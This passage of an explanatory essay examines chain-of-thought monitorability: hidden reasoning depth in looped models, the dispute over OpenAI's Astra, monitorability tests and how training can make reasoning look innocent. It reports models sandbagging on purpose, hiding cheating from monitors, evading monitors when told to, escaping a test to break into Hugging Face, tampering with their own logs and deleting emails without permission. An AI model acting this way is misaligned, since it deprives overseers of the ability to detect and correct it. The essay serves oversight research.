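Another of their experiments suggests that the model used little of the depth available to it. They took four of its solutions, averaging 420 tokens, and tried to reconstruct the activations from the finished text. An exact reconstruction takes hundreds of sequential passes, but three passes, each covering the whole text in parallel, gave the same most likely next token at 99.88% of positions. A long chain of reasoning hidden in the activations should not be so easy to reproduce in three passes. The result may reflect the training, which never used more than three passes, and a model trained with longer feedback might learn to use more depth.

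### Memories in activations

An agent could also save activations at the end of one session and load them in the next. If each session adds to what it loads, the chain of unwritten reasoning runs through all of them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that the number of layers in the model, the width of its activations and the length of its text then don't limit how long that chain can be. Multiplying the usual limit by the number of saves would give a new one, but they expect it to be too high to reassure anyone.

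Sheffield and colleagues worry somewhat less about this kind of memory than about Coconut, because its loop is much slower. They consider a variant of their measure that ignores loops that run only about once a day or week, but their main definition counts those loops. Neither paper tests how much such a memory would improve an agent, so we can't weigh the benefit against the lost legibility.

### What each kind of reasoning does better

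Xu and Sato compare how written reasoning and "latent" reasoning, their term for designs such as Coconut and looped transformers, would work through a circuit. A written chain computes one gate per token, so its length grows with the circuit's size. Latent reasoning can compute a whole level of gates at once because a list of activations can hold many results, so its number of steps is proportional to the circuit's depth. For example, combining 64 rearrangements in pairs takes 63 operations but only six rounds.

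The saving requires a model large enough to do all the work in a level at once. Such a model can solve every problem in TC1 in about log n latent steps. TC1 circuits use the same kinds of gates as TC0 circuits, but their depth grows like log n. With a written chain of the same length, a model can solve only problems in TC0. Latent steps have this advantage only if the two classes differ, which most specialists believe but nobody has proved.

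Small models trained on four tasks showed the expected pattern:

| Task | 4 loops | 8 loops | 8 written steps | 64 written steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combining 64 rearrangements | 0.8% | 100% | 0.8% | 100% |
| Finding whether a route exists | 95.8% | 99.0% | 81.0% | 100% |
| Evaluating arithmetic expressions | 99.4% | 99.7% | 47.3% | 82.5% |
| Counting the edits between two strings | 72.9% | 90.7% | 76.5% | 94.8% |

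A loop takes more computation than a written step because it reprocesses the whole text. Xu and Sato argue that the two take a similar amount of time, since modern chips handle the loop's parallel work efficiently. On three of the four tasks, written chains that were long enough scored at least as high as loops.

Written reasoning has an advantage where random choices help, because a model that samples its tokens makes random choices and records the results. To estimate how many of a million combinations satisfy a rule, it can write out 1,000 random ones, find that 50 of them do, and estimate 50,000. The latent steps in Xu and Sato's analysis are deterministic, so the model can't do this between tokens. When Xu and Sato trained models to produce random colourings of a network, the written version chose more evenly among the valid ones, while the looped version favoured a smaller set.

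The proof of this advantage assumes that randomised methods can approximate some counts that no efficient deterministic method can. Many complexity theorists instead expect that a deterministic program can replace any efficient randomised one without too much extra computation. A developer could also give a latent model random numbers to work with. The advantage in parallel work looks more secure because it comes from how much information a list of activations can hold.

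### The dispute over Astra

The question became a public dispute on 1 September 2026, two days before OpenAI published Astra's system card. The Information's *OpenAI Technique in 'Astra' Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that a new technique had improved the model but would make less of its thinking visible. The technique was recurrent depth, also called looping. The safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, quoted by Hashim, wrote that if this was true it "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, thought the company seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines.

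Pachocki replied that the depth of the computation graph in OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". He described chain-of-thought monitoring as fragile and getting worse, but for reasons unrelated to changes in architecture. In *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, Constantin (2026) points out that Pachocki also co-wrote the 2025 paper that asked developers to report changes like this one.

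His statement neither confirms nor denies that Astra uses loops. Kahn treats the looping as a fact and reports that OpenAI researchers said they had limited it to keep the reasoning legible. Raschka thinks looping is highly likely, but notes that OpenAI hadn't officially confirmed it and that a model with more ordinary layers would fit the statement equally well. Even a model shallower than GPT-4 would fit the statement.

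If the statement is accurate, Astra doesn't reason for hundreds of passes between one token and the next, which would be the most worrying possibility. But Sheffield and colleagues think it could still be two or three times as deep as its immediate predecessors, which may have been shallower than GPT-4. For example, if GPT-4 had a depth of 100 on some scale and a later model had 70, Astra could have up to 200, nearly three times the later model's depth. This estimate is inferred from one public sentence, and outsiders can't check it because OpenAI has never published GPT-4's design.

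A factor of two could still matter. In He and colleagues' experiment with rearrangements, doubling the layers from four to eight more than tripled the number of instructions that a small model could follow without writing. Astra can solve much harder mathematics without written steps than earlier models could, and OpenAI found in its own tests that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor. Extra depth or better training might explain both changes. Raschka suspects that more capable models make fewer mistakes and need less text. Nobody outside OpenAI has the evidence to separate these causes.

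Several of the experts Kahn interviewed were less worried about Astra than about what other companies might build next. Daniel Kokotajlo, who once worked on governance at OpenAI, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard with detailed technical specifications. Sheffield and colleagues suggest that companies with secret designs report their models' depth as a multiple of a public model's, measuring both the same way. In September, Pachocki promised more details of Astra's architecture.

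## Overseeing long reasoning through the text it leaves

If a model's opaque depth is low, long reasoning has to pass through text. People can read that text, but it may not contain what they need to know. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well one can tell what an AI system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. Usually another AI model, called a monitor, checks an agent's actions, its chain of thought or both. When the monitor flags something, the developer can block the action or ask a person to look at it.

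### Needing to write and tending to write

Korbak and colleagues give two reasons to expect useful evidence in a chain of thought. Some tasks need more steps than a model can do in its activations, so the model has to write some of them out. Models also tend to write out their reasoning on easier tasks, though they don't need to.

According to the argument from necessity, a model would probably need a lot of planning to cause the most severe harms, such as carrying out a sophisticated cyberattack or copying its own parameters out of a company unnoticed. The model would need to keep intermediate results somewhere during a long plan, and an ordinary transformer keeps them in the text it writes. Because models learn from human writing, this text is normally in a language people can read.

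Models' tendency to write out their reasoning has already exposed misbehaviour that they may have been able to carry out without writing any steps. Models have written "Let's hack" in their reasoning, or explained that they were transferring money because a website had told them to. This openness makes sense if training rewards only the final answer. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes the chain of thought as a private space in which the model learns that it won't be punished for its thoughts. But the tendency might disappear if training penalises long chains, or if the model learns that someone is reading them.

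When a monitor finds nothing wrong in a model's chain of thought, this is weak evidence that the model behaved well if it could have done the task without writing, and better evidence if the task was far beyond its unwritten ability. Tasks that far out of reach without writing are becoming rarer. Without writing any working, Astra can now solve mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes.

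Even on a hard task, a model needs to write down only what it can't hold in its activations, and a motive is short enough to stay there. Suppose an agent choosing a supplier favours one for a bad reason. It may need to write out a long comparison of costs, but the preference can stay in its activations and affect which costs it counts. *Astra is hard to monitor* compares this to a revolutionary whose notebook the secret police read, and who can still use it for train times and the price of eggs while keeping any plans out of it.

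Korbak and colleagues accept this limit. They also leave open whether the worst harms need difficult reasoning, especially once people routinely trust AI systems with important work. For example, an agent with access to a company's only backup could destroy that backup with one command.

### Influences that models leave out

Researchers can test whether a chain of thought leaves out something that influenced the answer by adding a hint to a multiple-choice question. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the hint probably caused the change, and the chain of thought should mention it. In Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), models often used such hints without mentioning them. A reader of those chains would have seen a plausible argument for the answer but no sign that the hint had influenced it.

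METR replied later that year that the text can still be highly informative. A model needs no reasoning to use a hint that gives away the answer, so it can easily leave the hint out of its text. When a model has to work something out before it can use the hint, that reasoning is much more likely to appear. The distinction between tendency and necessity applies here too, and it limits what the hint experiments show about long plans. It is less reassuring about biases, which may take as little reasoning to act on as a simple hint.

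### Three kinds of test

A chain of thought doesn't have to describe everything that happened inside the model to be useful to a monitor. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Monitorability*, therefore measure whether a monitor can correctly predict one particular fact about a model's behaviour. They use three kinds of test:

| Test | Set-up | What the monitor looks for |
|---|---|---|
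| Intervention | Compare the model's behaviour with and without an addition to the prompt, such as a hint | Signs that the addition changed the answer |
| Process | Set a problem with only a few known routes to the solution | The route the model took |
| Outcome | Set a task whose result reveals what the model did | Signs of that behaviour, such as cheating |

In one intervention test, researchers warned the model in the prompt that the company wouldn't deploy it if it showed advanced knowledge of cybersecurity. One chain of thought included the words "So choose C to be wrong. Do it." Another run gave a wrong answer with no such remark, and that run alone can't show whether the model answered wrongly on purpose or made a mistake. So the researchers compare many runs with and without the warning. An outcome test can be more direct. If no honest program can pass a set of tests but the model's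 program does, the model must have cheated.

The score combines two rates. The true positive rate, TPR, is the share of runs with the behaviour that the monitor flags. The true negative rate, TNR, is the share of other runs that it correctly leaves alone. Outside the intervention tests, which need an adapted version, the score is:

g-mean² = TPR × TNR

A monitor that flags every run scores zero, because its true negative rate is zero. One that flags half the runs at random scores 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25.

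The score has the advantage that it doesn't depend on how often a model misbehaves. Take a monitor that is right 99% of the time on both kinds of run, and give it 10,000 runs:

| Runs with misbehaviour | Caught | False alarms | Alarms that are right | g-mean² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 4,950 | 50 | 99% | 0.98 |
| 100 | 99 | 99 | 50% | 0.98 |
| 10 | About 10 | About 100 | 9% | 0.98 |

Researchers can therefore compare a model that cheats often with one that rarely does. But anyone who uses the monitor also has to deal with false alarms, which can outnumber real cases by ten to one when misbehaviour is rare. METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) suggests using measurements of monitors to decide how much monitoring a powerful agent needs. That decision also requires an estimate of how often the agent misbehaves.

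### What made models easier to monitor in 2025

Guan and colleagues tested monitoring in 24 environments, usually with GPT-5 Thinking as the monitor. The monitor did much better with only the chain of thought than with only the model's actions and final answers, and it generally did best with all three. Most of the leading reasoning models they tested were fairly easy to monitor, but not in every area. For example, the monitor often missed cases where a model changed its view to please the user.

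Longer chains of thought were usually easier to monitor, and monitorability was generally low when the chains were short or missing. The researchers changed the reasoning settings on the same models, so the result doesn't come merely from comparing hard tasks with easy ones.

Developers can therefore run a large model with little reasoning, or get similar results from a smaller model that reasons for longer and is easier to monitor. If the smaller model uses a tenth of the computation per token but writes twenty times as many tokens, it uses twice as much computation in total. OpenAI calls the extra computation and any loss of ability a "monitorability tax". Its evidence comes from a series of models that it trained only once each, and one of the middle-sized models didn't fit the trend.

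Asking the model a follow-up question, such as whether it had used a hint, also helped. Most of the benefit came from the new chain of thought the model wrote before answering, which revealed more than the answer did.

Reinforcement learning didn't appear to harm monitorability much. In two of OpenAI's large training runs, monitorability rose at first and then changed little. OpenAI warned that two runs were a small sample and that larger runs might turn out differently.

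### Why newer models are harder to monitor

By late 2026, OpenAI was much less optimistic. Its paper *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) tracks two abilities that could make monitoring harder. The first is how much a model can do without a chain of thought, and the second is controllability, or how well it can follow instructions about what its chain contains. Lower perplexity and some architecture changes improved reasoning without a chain, while reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase controllability. The researchers call both abilities imperfect stand-ins for monitorability, since a model may be able to hide something and never do it. They still expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their text.

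Lowering a model's perplexity, which means making it better at predicting text, may also improve its unwritten reasoning, because human writers skip steps. If a training document gives the product of 983 and 43 without showing the working, a model can predict the digits well only by doing some of the multiplication in its activations. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects evidence that prediction and unwritten reasoning consistently improve together, and asks every leading laboratory to publish the relationship for its own models. We can't tell from a correlation across successive models how much of the improvement in reasoning comes from better prediction, because newer models also tend to have more parameters and different designs.

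The proposed limits on perplexity might slow the growth of what a model can do without writing out its reasoning. But if they also pushed laboratories towards reinforcement learning, as Anthropic warned, models might get better at controlling their chains of thought.

In March 2026, OpenAI had reported nearly the opposite, that models were surprisingly bad at controlling their chains of thought. Larger models were somewhat better at it, but control fell with more training after pretraining and with longer reasoning. That trend was reassuring, but it lasted less than a year. Perhaps newer kinds of reinforcement learning have different effects, or some other change in training outweighs them.

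### The case of Astra

GPT-6 Astra shows how fast the change can be. In chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, it followed instructions about its reasoning 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5 Thinking, according to the system card quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*. In ordinary tests that didn't encourage it to hide anything, its chains also contained less evidence of misbehaviour than those of earlier models. It uses fewer tokens to reason, so a monitor has less to read.

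OpenAI considers Astra better aligned than its earlier models, and Mills (2026), in *AI models are becoming unknowable*, describes the result as a seesaw between safer behaviour and weaker monitoring. But OpenAI relies partly on the chain of thought to judge whether the behaviour is safer. If Astra's text reveals less of its reasoning, finding no problems there is weaker evidence of safety than it was for GPT-5.6 Sol.

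Tomek Korbak, by then at OpenAI, attributed the drop to a jump in intelligence, not to changes in the architecture or to training that directly rewarded certain kinds of chain of thought. *Astra is hard to monitor* argues that this can't be the whole explanation, because the drop is larger than the earlier trend would predict. The drop was also concentrated in tests where a model's reasoning could count against it, such as those involving destructive actions. This hints at another cause, but some of those tasks may simply need less writing. Outsiders don't have OpenAI's training records, which might settle the matter.

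AISI found similar changes at several companies. In their December report, Taylor and colleagues write that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than they had expected. When testers told models to get past a monitor, newer models succeeded more often than older ones, though monitors still caught nearly all attempts that required the most complicated actions. Google DeepMind has also acknowledged that Gemini 4 Argon is less monitorable than its predecessors, according to 凤凰网.

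Some models now write about being watched. In one test before release, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of runs whether someone was evaluating it, and Gemini 4 Argon wrote that the evaluators were reading its chain of thought. OpenAI's agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when the testers told them about a monitor. Researchers currently know that models think about this only because the models write it down, so they would not be able to tell a model that left such thoughts unwritten from one that never had them.

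OpenAI concluded from its own tests that Astra can't hide reasoning it needs inside unrelated text. It inferred that the risk is mostly limited to harmful tasks that need no written reasoning. This inference is hasty because, as the notebook example shows, a task may need a lot of writing, all of it harmless to read, while the part that would reveal the model's purpose needs none.

### Training that teaches models to look innocent

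When a monitor catches cheating in a model's chain of thought, developers can penalise the model for it during training. The OpenAI paper *CoT Monitoring* reports that a little of this pressure produced more capable and better-behaved agents. With too much, the agents kept cheating at a significant rate but stopped revealing it in their text, so the monitor found fewer problems and the training appeared to have worked.

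Developers can apply such pressure by accident. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* describes how some of the programs that graded OpenAI's recent models had access to the models' chains of thought. OpenAI presented evidence that this hadn't damaged monitorability, and the reviewer mostly agreed with its analysis. Anthropic had made the same mistake with models including Mythos and Opus 4.6.

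*Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* shows two ways that rewarding a model's output can change its chain of thought, even when the grader never sees the chain. A model that learns to write safe-looking answers may carry the habit over to its reasoning. Also, because the answer depends on the reasoning, a safe-looking chain makes a safe-looking answer more likely, so the reward strengthens both. The paper offers a countermeasure for each effect.

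Developers may still have good reasons to train the reasoning directly. Rewarding valid steps could make a model more reliable on work whose final result is hard to check. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says in its *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) that this could turn out to be the right approach even if it makes monitoring harder. Korbak and colleagues think a developer could justify a small loss of monitorability for a dramatic improvement in alignment. The developer would have to measure both, and the loss of monitorability is harder to see.

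Publishing chains of thought would let users report problems, but it has a similar drawback. A company that shows its model's reasoning to the public will want it to look presentable. Korbak and colleagues make no recommendation either way.

### Too much text to read

Most of the monitorability tests involve a single task, but agents can now work for days. The agents in the Navier–Stokes run wrote about 130 billion tokens. One person reading 250 words a minute would need 6.5 million hours, or 3,250 working years, to read them, assuming three quarters of a word per token. The average agent wrote 13 million tokens, which would still take about four months to read full-time.

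A model can read much faster, but reading the whole run once would cost about $1.3 million at the price Tirmazi and colleagues give for Claude Fable 5 ($8 for 800,000 tokens). OpenAI put the cost of the run itself in the "millions of dollars". A smaller monitor would be cheaper but might miss more.

The text would fill 130,000 windows of a million tokens each. If the monitor wrongly flagged 1% of harmless windows, there would be about 1,300 false alarms. Reading those windows in full would take a person more than 30 working years, so the monitor also has to identify the passage that triggered each alarm.

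Misbehaviour can also be spread over several context windows. In one session, an agent might give a test account wide permissions because a test needs them. A week later, another session might use that account to open customers' files. A monitor that sees one window at a time could miss this because each action looks ordinary on its own. The actions have to be connected, for example by a second monitor that reads the first one's reports on every session, though those reports, like any summary, can leave things out.

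Longer reasoning helps the overseer in one way, because a model that is hiding something has to keep hiding it. If each window carries an independent 5% chance that the model reveals what it is hiding and the monitor notices, the chance that it goes undetected for 100 windows is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. The chances may well not be independent, since a model that can hide something in one window can probably do so in the next. Still, AISI found that even recent models had trouble leaving out specified content when their reasoning ran to tens of thousands of words.

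This kind of oversight works only if a person or a monitor reads the text. In 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Do AI models want to be monitored?* points out that no monitor was reading the chains of thought in those tests, and that OpenAI found out what had happened only after the models had compromised outside systems.

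### Notes, summaries and logs as evidence

Memory files are a convenient place for an overseer to look. Suppose a run fills 100 windows of a million tokens each, and the agent passes 5,000 tokens of notes from each window to the next. The notes total about half a million tokens, or 0.5% of the full text. If a new session starts with an empty window, any plan from the previous session can reach it only through the notes, other files or the messages it receives.

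But a session can also arrive at the same plan without reading it in a note, because every session runs the same model. If the model would cheat whenever a test looks impossible, it would do so even without notes. Notes are therefore better evidence of what an agent has done and plans to do next than of its general tendencies. They may also be wrong or out of date, so a monitor should compare them with the code and the test results.

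Such memories are still usually stored as text. For *Loss of Oversight*, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 experts about how this and other conditions that oversight depends on might weaken. In a summary of the findings, Taylor warns that future systems might store memories as lists of numbers or keep changing their own parameters between sessions. An investigator could then know that a session had passed something on but be unable to read it. The agents on the unauthorised message board, by contrast, left messages and files that people could open.

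Compaction can remove evidence as well as rules. The summary may record that the agent changed a setting but not that it had considered the change risky, or it may state a guess as a fact. A monitor that starts from the summary has the same incomplete or mistaken information, and if the summary omits a rule, the monitor may be unable to recognise a violation. When gpt-oss-120b deleted emails without permission, the summary had usually left out the user's instruction to wait. A monitor with only the shortened history would have seen an agent tidying an inbox, as the user had asked.

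The harness can avoid this by saving the original transcript separately, even if the agent never reads it again. At about four characters per token, the 13 million tokens of an average Navier–Stokes agent would take up roughly 52 megabytes, so storage is not a major obstacle. Taylor recommends keeping enough of a record to reproduce and investigate worrying behaviour. The monitor should also receive the user's original rules word for word, for the same reason that the agent should.

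The agent must not be able to edit these records. According to 凤凰网, OpenAI's agents have tried to alter their own logs and weaken the monitoring of internal work. The agents were still open about this in their chains of thought, and METR found no evidence that any of them had successfully tampered with its reasoning. This outcome was good, but it depended on the agents failing to change the record.

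### Text that drifts from ordinary language

A complete transcript is of little use if its words no longer have their usual meanings. Early language models learned almost entirely from text that people had written or judged, but reinforcement learning for correct answers doesn't reward a model for being understood. Korbak and colleagues worry that much more of it could make chains of thought drift from readable English. DeepSeek's R1-Zero, which mixed English and Chinese, was an early example.

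Odd text isn't always a problem for a monitor. In Guan and colleagues' tests, strange grammar or invented words matter only if they stop the monitor from finding what it is looking for. A chain of thought in French, for example, is useless only to a monitor that can't read French. A familiar word used with a new meaning is more serious, because the monitor may misinterpret it without detecting the error.

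Long runs could make the text harder to oversee. Agents that exchange notes for weeks might develop a shorthand, as human teams do, without anyone intending to hide anything, and a harness that passes the notes on would preserve it. A simple check is to give the notes to a different model and see whether it can continue the work, as von Recum and colleagues did with partial chains of thought. If only the original model can use the notes, the overseer has reason to worry.

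### Making the text more informative

A monitor can detect a behaviour from a chain of thought only if chains that lead to it differ in some way from chains that don't. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, express this as mutual information, the amount by which knowing the chain, C, reduces uncertainty about the output, Y:

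I(C; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | C)

H(Y) is the uncertainty in bits before reading the chain, and H(Y | C) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Suppose a model cheats in half its runs, so there is one bit of uncertainty about whether it cheated in a given run. If a perfect reader could always tell from the chain, no uncertainty would remain and the mutual information would be one bit. If the reader could be 90% sure either way, about 0.47 bits would remain and the mutual information would be about 0.53 bits. If the chains looked the same whether or not the model cheated, the mutual information would be zero, and even a perfect reader could only guess.

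Some mutual information is necessary but not sufficient, because a real monitor may fail to extract what a perfect reader could, as with the chain in French.

Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe a later stage of training that rewards a model when its chain of thought is informative about its output. The method uses no monitor and no examples that people have labelled as good or bad, so, unlike penalising bad thoughts, it doesn't directly teach the model what a monitor looks for. It improved monitorability in all three models that researchers had deliberately made harder to monitor. One had learned to shorten its chains, one had been trained against a monitor, and one had been trained on artificial documents. In models that had not been altered this way, the method made unsafe responses easier for monitors to predict and the chain more relevant to the answer.

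This suggests that the loss can be partly reversed. But the reward is for predicting the output, not for explaining it. The agent with the favourite supplier could score well by announcing its choice early and clearly, and still leave out the reason. The method also trains on the chain of thought. Taylor advises developers to keep their most informative sources of evidence out of training, so that at least one check stays independent. A developer who trains for informative chains would need another check, and the natural candidates are the model's actions and activations.

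### Disclosing depth and reading activations

Companies could also report their models' opaque depth, which is how much serial reasoning the models can do between readable tokens. Redwood Research proposes that companies work with outside evaluators to produce verified reports. These would cover every general-purpose model at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier, including prototypes that a company uses only for its own research. The evaluators could interview employees without needing to see the secret designs, and employees would have a way to report false statements.

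Such reports would reveal a sudden move to long hidden recurrence, even if a company never released the model. They would be less useful for detecting gradual change, since a model can learn to do more in its activations while its depth stays the same. Publishing the unwritten time horizon, as draganover suggests, would reveal some of that change. Korbak and colleagues also want companies to use monitorability results in their decisions, for example by going back to an earlier version of a model if training has made its reasoning harder to read.

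Monitoring reasoning that never reaches the text requires reading the model's activations. Probes have already recovered intermediate results from activations over a row of dots, and have predicted answers before a model wrote them. Taylor reports that some companies are starting to use simple probes in their products, while more advanced methods remain experimental and aren't ready for safety-critical work. OpenAI is looking into activation monitoring as an alternative to reading chains of thought.

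A developer trains a probe on examples in which the behaviour is already known, so the probe may miss a kind of misbehaviour that nobody has thought to collect. Further reinforcement learning may also cause drift by changing how the model represents a concept, and a probe that worked before the training could then fail without warning. Taylor lists measuring this drift among the most useful projects for researchers outside the large companies.
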